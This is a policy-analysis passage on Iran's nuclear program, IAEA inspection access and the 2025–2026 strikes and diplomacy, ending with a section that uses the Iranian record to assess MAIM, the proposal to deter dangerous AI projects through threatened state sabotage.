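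A simple calculation shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose that a government has a 5 per cent chance each year of deciding to build a bomb and needs one year to do it. Over ten years it has nine chances to decide in time, so the probability that it ends up with a bomb is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{9} = 37\%$$

Suppose that an attack adds two years to the work. Only seven chances remain, and the probability falls to 30 per cent if the government is no more eager than before. But if the attack raises the yearly chance of a decision from 5 to 6.4 per cent, the probability returns to 37 per cent. Over four years the delay matters more, and the probability drops from 14 per cent to about 6 even with the stronger motive. These numbers are invented, but they show why two people can agree about the damage and disagree about whether the strikes were wise. An attacker who expects to use the delay to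 reach a settlement, or to strike again, can value two years highly.

Iran differed from Iraq in two ways. It already had the knowledge and the uranium, so it could have built a bomb much sooner after deciding to than Iraq could have under Saddam. But Israeli intelligence had deeply penetrated its government, and Iranian leaders had good reason to fear that Israel would notice such a decision. By the end of 2025 Iran had not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no government had shown that Iran was making a weapon. Six months is too short to settle the question, and the inspectors who might have settled it had lost their access.

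### Inspectors in and out

The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. On 25 June Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. Under the law, inspectors would need approval from the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body. Iranian officials accused the agency of sharing information that helped the attackers choose targets, and of not condemning the attacks strongly enough.

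A small episode added to this suspicion. After an inspection of Fordow on 14 May, two inspectors mistakenly took pages of the plant's design questionnaire back to Vienna. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and said they contained nothing that compromised the site's security. In August Iran demanded the removal of both inspectors anyway, according to the IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

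In the same month, Iran proposed that the IAEA request each inspection case by case. Grossi replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended. They compromised in Cairo on 9 September. For undamaged plants, the agency would give notice of its visits in the usual way. For the bombed ones, Iran would first send a report on the plants and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", and the two sides would then discuss how to check it. The agreement therefore offered inspectors a way to regain access to the 440.9 kg of uranium but set no date.

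Under the agreement, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station and four facilities in Tehran by mid-November, but none of the seven bombed plants that had held nuclear material, according to the IAEA's November report (2025). Iran had also not sent the agency its report on the bombed plants.

### Snapback and the expiry date

By then Britain, France and Germany had used the last measure available to them under the 2015 agreement. In July they had offered to postpone the October deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let the inspectors return and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. They judged that Iran had not met these conditions, and on 28 August they started the 30-day period by notifying the Security Council that Iran was in serious breach.

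The Cairo agreement came 12 days later, but the E3 did not think it was enough. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and only four of its 15 members supported it. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also got four votes. The old UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

Russia and China could not block the sanctions but refused to recognize them. They and Iran argued that the Europeans had broken the agreement first by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and so had no right to invoke it. The E3 replied that they had never left the agreement, unlike the United States when it tried snapback in 2020, and that Iran now held almost 50 times the permitted stock of enriched uranium. The E3 had the better case on the text, since the resolution let any participant trigger snapback and they were still participants,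 but Iran's complaint about the missing benefits was accurate.

The restored resolutions again required Iran to suspend all enrichment and revived the asset freezes and the bans on arms and missile trade. The European Union brought back its oil embargo and banking sanctions. The economic effect was limited because American secondary sanctions had already driven off most of Iran's customers, and because China, which bought nearly all of Iran's remaining oil exports, did not accept that the UN measures were in force.

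On 18 October, the date set ten years earlier for the Council's involvement to end, Iran, Russia and China declared that the resolution endorsing the agreement had expired, along with all its restrictions. Western governments held that the older resolutions had replaced it three weeks before, but on either view none of the 2015 limits remained in force.

On 20 November the IAEA's board sided with the Western reading and told Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the restored resolutions. The same day, Iran wrote to him that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid". Iran still allowed some inspections. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, but none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Satellite pictures showed vehicles coming and going at the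 entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

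## The 2026 war and the loss of inspection

In January 2026 IAEA inspectors were still working in Iran. The Washington Times (2026) reported that they had visited 13 undamaged nuclear sites since the previous June, and Rafael Grossi was again asking Iran to let them into the bombed ones. The United States and Iran had also resumed negotiations. On 16 February Grossi met Abbas Araghchi in Geneva to discuss the technical questions, according to the IAEA (2026). The next day he attended indirect talks between the two governments and offered options for verifying a deal.

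Further talks that month ended without an agreement, though the mediator reported progress. On 27 February the IAEA told its members that satellite pictures showed regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that inspectors could not explain the activity. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026) reports that the agency also singled out Isfahan, where Iran had stored near-weapons-grade uranium and had declared a fourth enrichment plant that no inspector had ever seen.

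The United States and Israel attacked the next day. Their strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and in a video Donald Trump urged Iranians to "seize control of your destiny", as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* recounts. Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the region, including data centers, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The United States responded by blockading Iran's ports. The intense fighting killed thousands of people, mostly in Iran and Lebanon, and lasted about 40 days, until a ceasefire in April.

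Iran had now come under attack twice in nine months while negotiating with the United States. Its leaders had little reason to believe that talking would protect them, but they were negotiating again within weeks of the ceasefire, as Pauly would expect of a government facing severe harm.

### Which nuclear sites the war hit

Early reports conflicted on whether the strikes had hit nuclear facilities. On 2 March Grossi told the IAEA board that he had no indication that they had. The Jerusalem Post reported that Reza Najafi, Iran's envoy, told reporters at the same meeting that the attackers had struck Natanz the day before. On 3 March the agency reported recent damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. It detected no new damage to the plant itself, which it said the June strikes had already severely damaged (JNS's *IAEA detects fresh damage to Iran’s Natanz nuclear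 facility* quotes the announcement). This finding superseded Grossi's statement and confirmed Najafi's claim that Natanz had been a target.

Later strikes are better documented. Kurdistan24's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Iranian Heavy Water Plant Damaged After Israeli Strike* describes two strikes on 27 March. Iran's foreign ministry accused the United States of bombing an unfinished power station at Darkhovin, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026).

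| Site | Date in 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, underground enrichment plant | About 1 March | The IAEA saw damage to the entrances only |
| Khondab, near Arak, heavy-water plant | 27 March | Israel said it struck the plant, and the IAEA judged it severely damaged and out of operation |
| Ardakan, uranium ore plant | 27 March | Israel said it struck the plant, and Iran reported the attack to the IAEA |
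| Darkhovin, unfinished power station | July | Iran's accusation |

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) adds a site at Karaj to the list, so it is well established that the war hit nuclear sites again. But these strikes did little to block Iran's shortest route to a bomb. The heavy-water plant was meant to supply a reactor that Iran never finished. The ore plant matters mainly to a country that needs new uranium, and Iran already had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium in gas form. None of the strikes in the table is known to have hit that stockpile.

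In May the same institute went further, claiming that the war had also crippled Iran's work on turning uranium into a weapon. Its case, summarized in Vilches Arguello (2026), *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, rests on the destruction of key facilities and the deaths of people central to the effort. If this is right, Iran would need longer to build a bomb after it had the material. But no inspector has checked the damage, and this part of a weapons program was hard to observe even before the war. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn agrees that the attacks set Iran back, but expects them to leave a weakened, embittered government more determined than ever to build a bomb. The attacks could have both damaged the program and strengthened the government's resolve, as Israel's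 raid on Osirak did in Iraq.

### The June memorandum

The two governments negotiated a short interim text in May. By early June the talks had stalled, partly because Iran made progress conditional on Israeli restraint in Lebanon and Gaza, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* (2026). The talks revived within days. On 17 June Trump, in France, and President Masoud Pezeshkian, in Iran, each signed a 14-point memorandum.

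American officials had read the text aloud to reporters that day, and Republic World's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* reproduces much of it. The table below also draws on Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026) and i24NEWS's *Full text of US-Iran MoU read aloud by senior administration official* (2026).

| Subject | From signing | Left for a final agreement, due in 60 days |
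|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Permanent end on all fronts, including Lebanon | US forces to leave Iran's vicinity within 30 days of it |
| Shipping | US to lift its blockade within 30 days; Iran to let ships through without charge for 60 days | Iran to discuss with Oman how to run the strait in future |
| Sanctions | Waivers for Iranian oil; no new sanctions | End of all sanctions, on a schedule to be agreed |
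| Reconstruction | | Plan worth at least $300 billion |
| Nuclear program | Iran to keep the "status quo" | Dilution of highly enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision; talks on enrichment |

The text called for diluting uranium "at minimum", so Washington could still ask for more, and it waived American sanctions without permanently ending them, as AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported. The United States also promised to end resolutions of the UN Security Council and the IAEA board, which it could not do without other governments' votes. The promise to stop fighting covered both countries' "allies in the current war", but Israel did not sign the text.

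Dilution would have been worth a good deal. To bring 440.9 kg of uranium from 60 per cent down to 3.67 per cent, the limit in the 2015 agreement, Iran would have to mix in this much natural uranium:

$$440.9 \times \frac{60 - 3.67}{3.67 - 0.711} \approx 8{,}400 \text{ kg}$$

The mixture would weigh about 8,800 kg, more than 40 times the stock Iran could keep under the 2015 agreement. It would still contain enough uranium-235 for about ten bombs. But the work needed for each bomb would rise from about 62 to 1,460 separative work units, so one cascade of 170 IR-6 centrifuges would take almost 21 months instead of four weeks. Inspectors would also have to weigh and sample the uranium before Iran diluted it, so they would learn how much of the missing stock was still there.

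Acton, who blamed loose wording for the failures of 2003 and 2004, wrote the day after the signing that the memorandum was also too loosely worded. It did not define the "status quo" that Iran promised to keep. Iran was already cleaning up and securing its bombed sites, and Acton asked whether it could dig out buried enriched uranium in the name of safety. Washington would call that a breach, but the text did not clearly forbid it. He thought the promise "to discuss the issue of enrichment" was no more likely to end enrichment than the "objective guarantees" of 2004.

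The clause was also weak because nobody outside Iran knew what the status quo was. Inspectors had not seen the main stock of uranium for a year.

An unnamed American official answered the criticism by saying that "people shouldn't read too much into the language" and that the understandings between the two governments mattered more. Acton replied that Iran might or might not honor written terms but would almost certainly ignore unwritten ones. The interim agreement of 2013 lends the official some support, since it held although it left Iran's right to enrich unsettled. But that agreement spelled out the freeze, and inspectors checked it daily. The memorandum had neither detailed terms nor daily inspections, so the administration was relying on trust between governments that had been at war two months earlier.

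Acton wanted Washington to keep carrying out the memorandum while it negotiated a precise agreement, and to accept a larger Iranian program in return. Zohar Palti, a former Mossad intelligence chief, also wants exact terms, but much stricter ones. In the Washington Institute's *A "Good Deal" with Iran?*, he asks for at least 50 years of limits, no advanced centrifuges, preferably no enrichment at all, and inspections without notice. He says his list describes what would be sufficient, not what Tehran is likely to accept. Exact wording therefore does not settle how much of its program Iran may keep, which the Europeans and Iran also failed to agree on in 2005.

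### How the memorandum collapsed

For two weeks the memorandum seemed to be working. On 24 June Grossi said that inspections in Iran would go ahead and that he was working out the arrangements, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). American and Iranian delegations then met in Doha, mainly to discuss the Strait of Hormuz, and planned to meet again after Khamenei's funeral, according to Reuters' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2 July 2026).

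Araghchi says fighting resumed 15 days after the June agreement, which would be at about the time of the Doha meeting. By 20 July Iran was accusing the United States of the Darkhovin strikes, and a week later AP's *Three-day lull in fighting boosts hopes for US-Iran breakthrough* (2026) described a pause in the attacks. Pakistan said on 11 August that the two sides were close to "some sort" of deal, according to The Straits Times' *Pakistan says US and Iran close to 'some sort' of deal* (2026). Geo News' *Qatar seeks Iran talks as US doubles down on sanctions* (2026) reported that by the end of the month both had halted their attacks, but the talks were still stuck and the United States had turned to economic pressure.

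The memorandum broke down over the strait before anyone could test its nuclear clauses. Iran had promised only its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage. The United States was to restore traffic to Iran's ports in proportion to the traffic Iran restored through the strait, so each government could wait for the other to move first. Iran demanded that ships use a designated route and coordinate with its armed forces, and the US Navy escorted ships that refused. The breakdown supports Acton's general argument, although his article concerned the nuclear terms. But each government also wanted to decide who could sail through the strait, and insisting on a more exact text might have prevented any memorandum.

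### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran when the war began. Grossi told his board in June that inspectors had returned to the Bushehr power station around the start of the month but had gone to no other declared site (IAEA, 2026). Press accounts of later visits differ. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports only one visit since June 2025, in mid-September 2026, which cannot be right because inspectors visited many undamaged plants before the war. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report based on the IAEA's own document, mentions two visits to Bushehr in the three months to mid-November. According to all these accounts, inspectors have not entered the bombed enrichment sites.

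Inspectors have much less access than before the war, when Iran closed to them only the plants that the 2025 strikes had damaged. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Iran's parliament interpreted its 2025 law on inspections more strictly after the new strikes.

In September the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the IAEA board to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement. The board had found Iran in breach in June 2025 but had put off the report. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) called the referral "completing a procedural step". The board approved it over Russian and Chinese objections, the first time it had reported Iran in 20 years. The 2006 referral had opened the way to UN sanctions, but this one added little pressure because Western governments already considered the old sanctions back in force,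 and Russia or China could veto new ones.

The IAEA's report of 13 November lists 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and another 8,599.6 kg at lower levels, none of which the agency can locate or verify. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of this material. His statement reflects a lack of measurements rather than a finding of diversion, and it would be true even if every container were still where Iran left it in June 2025.

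The concern about Isfahan is more specific. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the agency does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant there or whether it contains nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded in 2025 that Iran meant to put the plant inside the tunnels at Isfahan, which the June 2025 strikes heavily damaged. Grossi believes that almost half of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was also in tunnels there. If both are right, Iran may have uranium and space for centrifuges in the same mountain, though nobody has shown that it has installed any centrifuges there.

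### Iran's reasons for refusing

Iranian officials have given several reasons for keeping inspectors out. In August Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organization, said the IAEA first needed an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In November Iran wrote to the agency that normal inspections would not return "until the root causes of the present situation are addressed", and complained of Trump's repeated threats to attack its nuclear facilities. On 29 November Eslami said the IAEA must condemn the American and Israeli strikes before it could ask for access, according to *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* in Savage Minds, a newsletter sympathetic to Tehran.

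Iran's legal case for suspending inspections is weak. Its safeguards agreement has no clause that suspends them when another state threatens it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are in danger, but Iran has not done so. It wants to remain a member while setting aside the obligation that other members care about most. The IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an "unprecedented situation", according to Hürriyet Daily News, but says it could return at short notice and faces no technical obstacle.

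The demand for condemnation is also hard to defend as a condition for access, because a stronger statement from Grossi would not make an inspection safer. He told his board in June that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". He did not single out the United States or Israel, both of which had attacked nuclear sites in Iran, and Iranians can fairly call that timid.

On 18 November Iran's mission in Vienna said that attackers could use what inspectors learned to choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). Iran points out that both wars came soon after IAEA findings. Israel attacked in June 2025 a day after the board's vote, and the 2026 war began a day after a critical report. But governments need more than a day to prepare such attacks, so the findings can at most have helped to justify them.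 No public evidence shows that inspectors passed on information that guided a strike, and Western intelligence services knew about Fordow before inspectors did.

The IAEA now needs to establish where the 60 per cent uranium is and whether Iran has centrifuges nearby, and those facts would also be the most useful to an attacker. The agency's confidential reports go to its member states, including the United States, and journalists often see them the same day. Even if every inspector were discreet, a truthful report that the uranium was in a particular tunnel would reach the Pentagon. Iran is right about this risk, and a milder form of it existed when the agency's centrifuge counts let outsiders judge the effects of Stuxnet.

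Iran's secrecy creates another danger, because a government that can't see the uranium may assume the worst and attack. But inspectors had been in Fordow 12 days before American bombers struck it, which gives little support to the claim, in a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, that openness is the surest protection against attack. Access makes an attack less likely only if the other side is willing to be reassured by what inspectors find, and Iran has grounds to doubt that. Inspectors could partly address this by confirming the total amount of uranium without reporting its location, but the agency's members would probably want to know more. Grossi has instead asked for "gradual measures" that could lead back to normal inspections.

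The dispute grew worse in November, when the US State Department offered up to $20 million, and possibly relocation, for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and said it could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi wrote to Tehran on 12 November that his staff would protect confidential information. No evidence has emerged that any inspector responded, and the offer was probably aimed at Iranian scientists and officials, who know far more than inspectors do. But it was open to anyone, and it made the agency's promise of confidentiality harder to believe when Grossi was asking Iran to rely on it. The offer also seems inconsistent with Trump's claim that month that the United States knew "everything they say".

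A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the IAEA board (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Both sides are partly right. The strikes ended access to the bombed sites, and the United States, which now demands that access back, helped carry them out. But Iran had been cutting back inspections since 2021, long before Fordow was bombed, and its conditions for restoring them keep changing. Iran probably fears another attack, but it also seems to be withholding access to use in negotiations.

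But Iran had been cutting back inspections since 2021, years before the bombing of Fordow, and its conditions for restoring them keep changing. Iran probably does fear another attack, but it also seems to be withholding access to use in negotiations.

### Mediation by Qatar and Pakistan

American and Iranian officials talked again at the UN General Assembly in September, without result. By then Trump had lost interest in reviving the June terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 12 November he suggested that no deal was needed. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the next day that military action was unnecessary because "the economic pain that we are inflicting on that regime is so great".

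Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'* reports that Washington has asked, through mediators, for written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. The administration apparently decided after June that the wording mattered. Araghchi says that Iran will discuss the 60 per cent uranium but will not send it abroad, and will settle enrichment only as part of a wider agreement. He also asked what the point of an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed.

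The two governments also disagree about what to discuss first. Araghchi has set seven conditions for fully reopening the strait or starting comprehensive talks. According to Shorouk News, they include an end to the blockade, a ceasefire on all fronts and relief from sanctions. The United States wants the nuclear program on the agenda from the start. The blockade is its main means of making Iran discuss the uranium, but Iran is reluctant to do so while the blockade continues.

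In late November Iran's ambassador to Pakistan said Tehran was reviewing proposals from both mediators (Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*). On 29 November Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported that two more oil tankers had struck mines in the strait. On 1 December a Qatari official said contacts were continuing and he still hoped for a breakthrough. Araghchi says Iran's official nuclear doctrine has not changed, but its experts are still discussing it.

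## What Iran's case says about threatening to sabotage AI projects

Some AI researchers want states to deter each other from building the most dangerous AI systems by threatening to sabotage the projects. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, backed if necessary by air strikes on rogue data centers, as David Abecassis recalls in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*.

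### The threat and its ladder

Hendrycks and his co-authors write about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They expect that a state with sole control of it could build weapons no rival could resist, perhaps including some that neutralize a nuclear arsenal. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. They argue that rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would hold back.

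Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, calls this the most plausible path to dominance, because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close.

The attacks would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a model. It could then move to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would show that the attacker was willing to go further and would give the target a chance to stop. To keep this escalation stable, states would tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centers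 far from cities, and avoid fortifying them so heavily as to alarm rivals.

The threat is also supposed to help governments obtain inspections. A state that could sabotage a rival's project could demand to inspect it instead, and would then depend less on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to get through a dangerous period until states can agree on something easier to verify.

### Objections and replies

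*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government can see missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be almost sure of hitting back. AI progress comes in small steps, so a state can always take one more without crossing an obvious line. Its rivals may not see the project or may misjudge what its models can do. If they attack, the developers can move their training elsewhere.

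Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these are the wrong standards, because nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack afterward, while MAIM is a threat to stop a project before it succeeds. They also deny that a threat needs an exact red line. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to react. They attribute most of the danger of miscalculation to the race itself, which would tempt states to sabotage each other even without a written doctrine.

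That last reply is partly convincing, but a doctrine can make the temptation worse. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr thinks it would lead each side to study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity and be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one state gains control over the rest. If so, there would be little reason for a preventive attack.

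Mazarr's colleague Iskander Rehman and others at RAND also object that a state loses about as much by halting an AI program as by having it sabotaged. This is a serious problem under the inequality used earlier for sanctions on Iran, $(p - q)\,c > v$. If the demand is to abandon a project and the threat is only to destroy it, the loss from punishment, $c$, is about equal to the loss from giving way, $v$. Complying lowers the chance of punishment by $p - q$, which can't be more than 1, so the left side can never exceed the right.

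Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful if it steers a state away from the riskiest methods. A ban on recursion alone would leave the rest of a country's AI industry running, which would make $v$ in the inequality smaller, so the government might comply. Netanyahu's 2012 red line, which seems to have held, was similarly narrow. But a government that expects its rivals to sabotage it anyway still has little reason to comply.

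MAIM's defenders have written much more about the threat than about this promise of restraint. Mazarr puts the promise first. He wants the United States and China to commit formally not to attack each other's AI progress, but concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

Few people in this debate have drawn on Iran directly. Three months after the strikes of June 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja published a one-clause comparison of MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation, for *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, that whether Iran gets the bomb depends on American strategy. Abecassis cites Stuxnet as evidence that sabotage has limited reach. None of them examines the Iranian record in detail, so the comparisons that follow are not theirs, and either side might dispute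 them.

### Finding the project and judging it

Outsiders discovered Iran's program late, but once they had found a plant, they could measure the weight and enrichment level of its uranium and work from the known capacity of its centrifuges. Netanyahu's red line seems to have worked although he never gave a figure for it, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that a threat can be effective without an exact threshold. But the vagueness did little harm there because everyone was counting the same material.

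AI has no measure of progress equivalent to kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, computing capacity and data centers, because better algorithms can matter as much and are much harder to see. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington.

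MIRI's essay points out that even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model can also improve substantially after training, when engineers connect it to other tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from a distance capabilities that the developers themselves often misjudge. Arnold writes that it might mistake a large purchase of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the buyer was only setting up a national cloud service, or it might miss a real breakthrough.

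An AI project is in one respect easier to find than a nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. It is harder to tell what the computers are doing. Iran's case suggests how much this matters, because governments disagreed about Iran's purpose even when they knew its plants well. With AI, states would probably disagree about what the system can do as well as what it is for.

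### How much time sabotage buys

Iran lost about two months of production when Stuxnet broke some of its centrifuges, though estimates of the total delay range from nothing to two years. Estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes ran from less than six months to "many years". In both cases the attackers' governments disagreed about what the attacks had achieved. A state that sabotaged an AI project would face the same uncertainty and would have to decide quickly whether to attack again.

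Subtle sabotage of a training run would probably delay a developer less than broken centrifuges delayed Iran. Developers monitor a model closely while it trains and save copies along the way, so they can go back to the last good copy if someone corrupts the run, even if they take a while to notice. Destroying the hardware would cause a longer delay. But MIRI's essay argues that a worm like Stuxnet would have to work on different makes of chips in buildings run by different companies, and that operators could switch off the power once they saw it spreading.

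Abecassis supports this with an estimate that Stuxnet affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. That figure is about right if the worm broke 1,000 of the 8,692 machines installed at Natanz, but it doesn't show the most damage that sabotage can do. Stuxnet's designers kept the damage low so that Iran would blame its own engineering. An open attack that cut the power at Natanz in 2025 probably wrecked about 15,000 machines.

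A given delay can matter more in AI than it did in Iran, because AI capabilities may grow exponentially. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every four months, and that sabotage stops one project for six months while its rival carries on. The rival's measure will then have grown by a factor of

$$2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

This assumes that both projects started level and grow at the same steady rate whenever they are running, that the attack halted all progress without destroying earlier work, and that the rival lost nothing. Iran was working toward a fixed quantity of material, so a delay only postponed when it could have enough, whereas in a race the same delay also changes who is ahead.

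The figure of 2.8 is misleading. It is a ratio of scores on some measure, and a state that scores 2.8 times as high on a test is not 2.8 times as powerful. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China has been about six months behind the United States in recent years. At the assumed rate of growth, that gap is also a factor of 2.8, and it has not given either country dominance over the other.

A complete stop is also unlikely. Researchers can keep designing the next model while their machines are down, and a team that restored a saved copy might lose only three weeks, which would leave it about 11 per cent behind. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. If the measure doubled once a year, a six-month gap would amount to a factor of 1.4. If a recursion cut the doubling time to one month, the factor would be 64, which is roughly why Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about small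 leads.

Finally, the rival may lose time too, and if each side loses six months, neither gains on the other. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, Abecassis often saw the players for the United States and China covertly sabotage each other, after which both projects continued more slowly.

To slow a project for long, an attacker would have to keep attacking. If sabotage set the target back six months every year, its effective doubling time would lengthen from four months to eight. After two years its measure would have grown 8-fold and its rival's 64-fold. Iran's opponents never achieved a slowdown like that by covert means. Iran patched its systems after Stuxnet, and the attacks of 2020 and 2021 hit different parts of the program each time.

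### How the target responds

Iran answered attacks and threats by moving work underground or to better-protected sites. AI developers would find this harder. A cascade that can enrich uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade fits in a small building, while a frontier training run needs an enormous supply of electricity and cooling.

Dispersal may be easier for AI than for enrichment. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to spread training over several sites, and they think a determined enough government could also build hardened data centers underground. The American industry is already large and scattered, which Mazarr thinks helps protect it, and he would hide, disperse and defend more of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses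 against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition to AGI however fast it happens.

This advice contradicts MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja welcome the cost of hardening, since money spent on protection is not available for research. They add that a rival that hardened its projects, refused transparency and ignored milder attacks would confirm its belligerent intentions. Iran's case gives reason to doubt that inference. Iran said it built Fordow as a fallback because of threats to bomb Natanz, and Western governments took the plant as evidence that Iran wanted a bomb. The Iranian files that Israel later took support the Western reading, but a government that only wanted protection might have dug the same tunnels, so hardening is weak evidence of intent when the observer has been making threats.

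Sabotage may also lead the target to speed up. The attacks of 2020 and 2021 seem to have hastened steps that Iran had already prepared, including 60 per cent enrichment. AI companies that are already racing have held back fewer such steps, but their governments could still respond to sabotage by giving them money, electricity and secrecy they would otherwise lack.

The effect on inspection is the most discouraging part of the record for MAIM. MIRI's essay argues that the proposal is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack projects that cross a line unless it can tell when they have crossed it, but it is supposed to use that threat to get the inspections that would show this. Abecassis concludes that states might have to threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, which he calls apparently unprecedented. The sanctions on Iran's oil and banks came close to this, though they used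 economic harm instead of physical attack. After those sanctions and the American concession on enrichment, Iran agreed to the widest inspections it ever accepted.

Sabotage reduced inspection in Iran, where inspectors lost access after both the attack at Karaj and the bombing of 2025. Anyone who expects threats of sabotage to lead to inspections of data centers should therefore explain why a state would show its rivals the facilities they had threatened to destroy.

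### Drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf

In March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. These were commercial sites, and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a frontier model. But the strikes support one of the physical claims behind MAIM, that a data center is a large, fixed building dependent on power and cooling, which a nearby state can damage with ordinary military drones.

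Iran's strikes are weak evidence for the rest of the proposal. Iran was already under heavy attack, so it risked less by striking than a state at peace would. It didn't have to work out which building held a dangerous project or judge how far that project had advanced, and nobody's lead in AI depended on the result. The sites were also near Iran, while most leading American laboratories train their models much farther from any enemy. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that very few states could bomb AI facilities in the United States, and that none could do it anonymously.

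### Anonymous attacks and clear threats

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects sabotage of its project has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is. They are right about that incentive, but they also want early attacks on the escalation ladder to warn the target that it has crossed a line. The warning fails if the target mistakes the attack for a fault, and the target cannot negotiate with an attacker it can't identify.

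Stuxnet could not convey a threat to Iran while it was secret. The later explosions at Natanz conveyed a clearer threat, since Iran assumed that Israel was responsible. But Israel was outside the Vienna talks, and Iran could not have ended the attacks by reaching a deal there.

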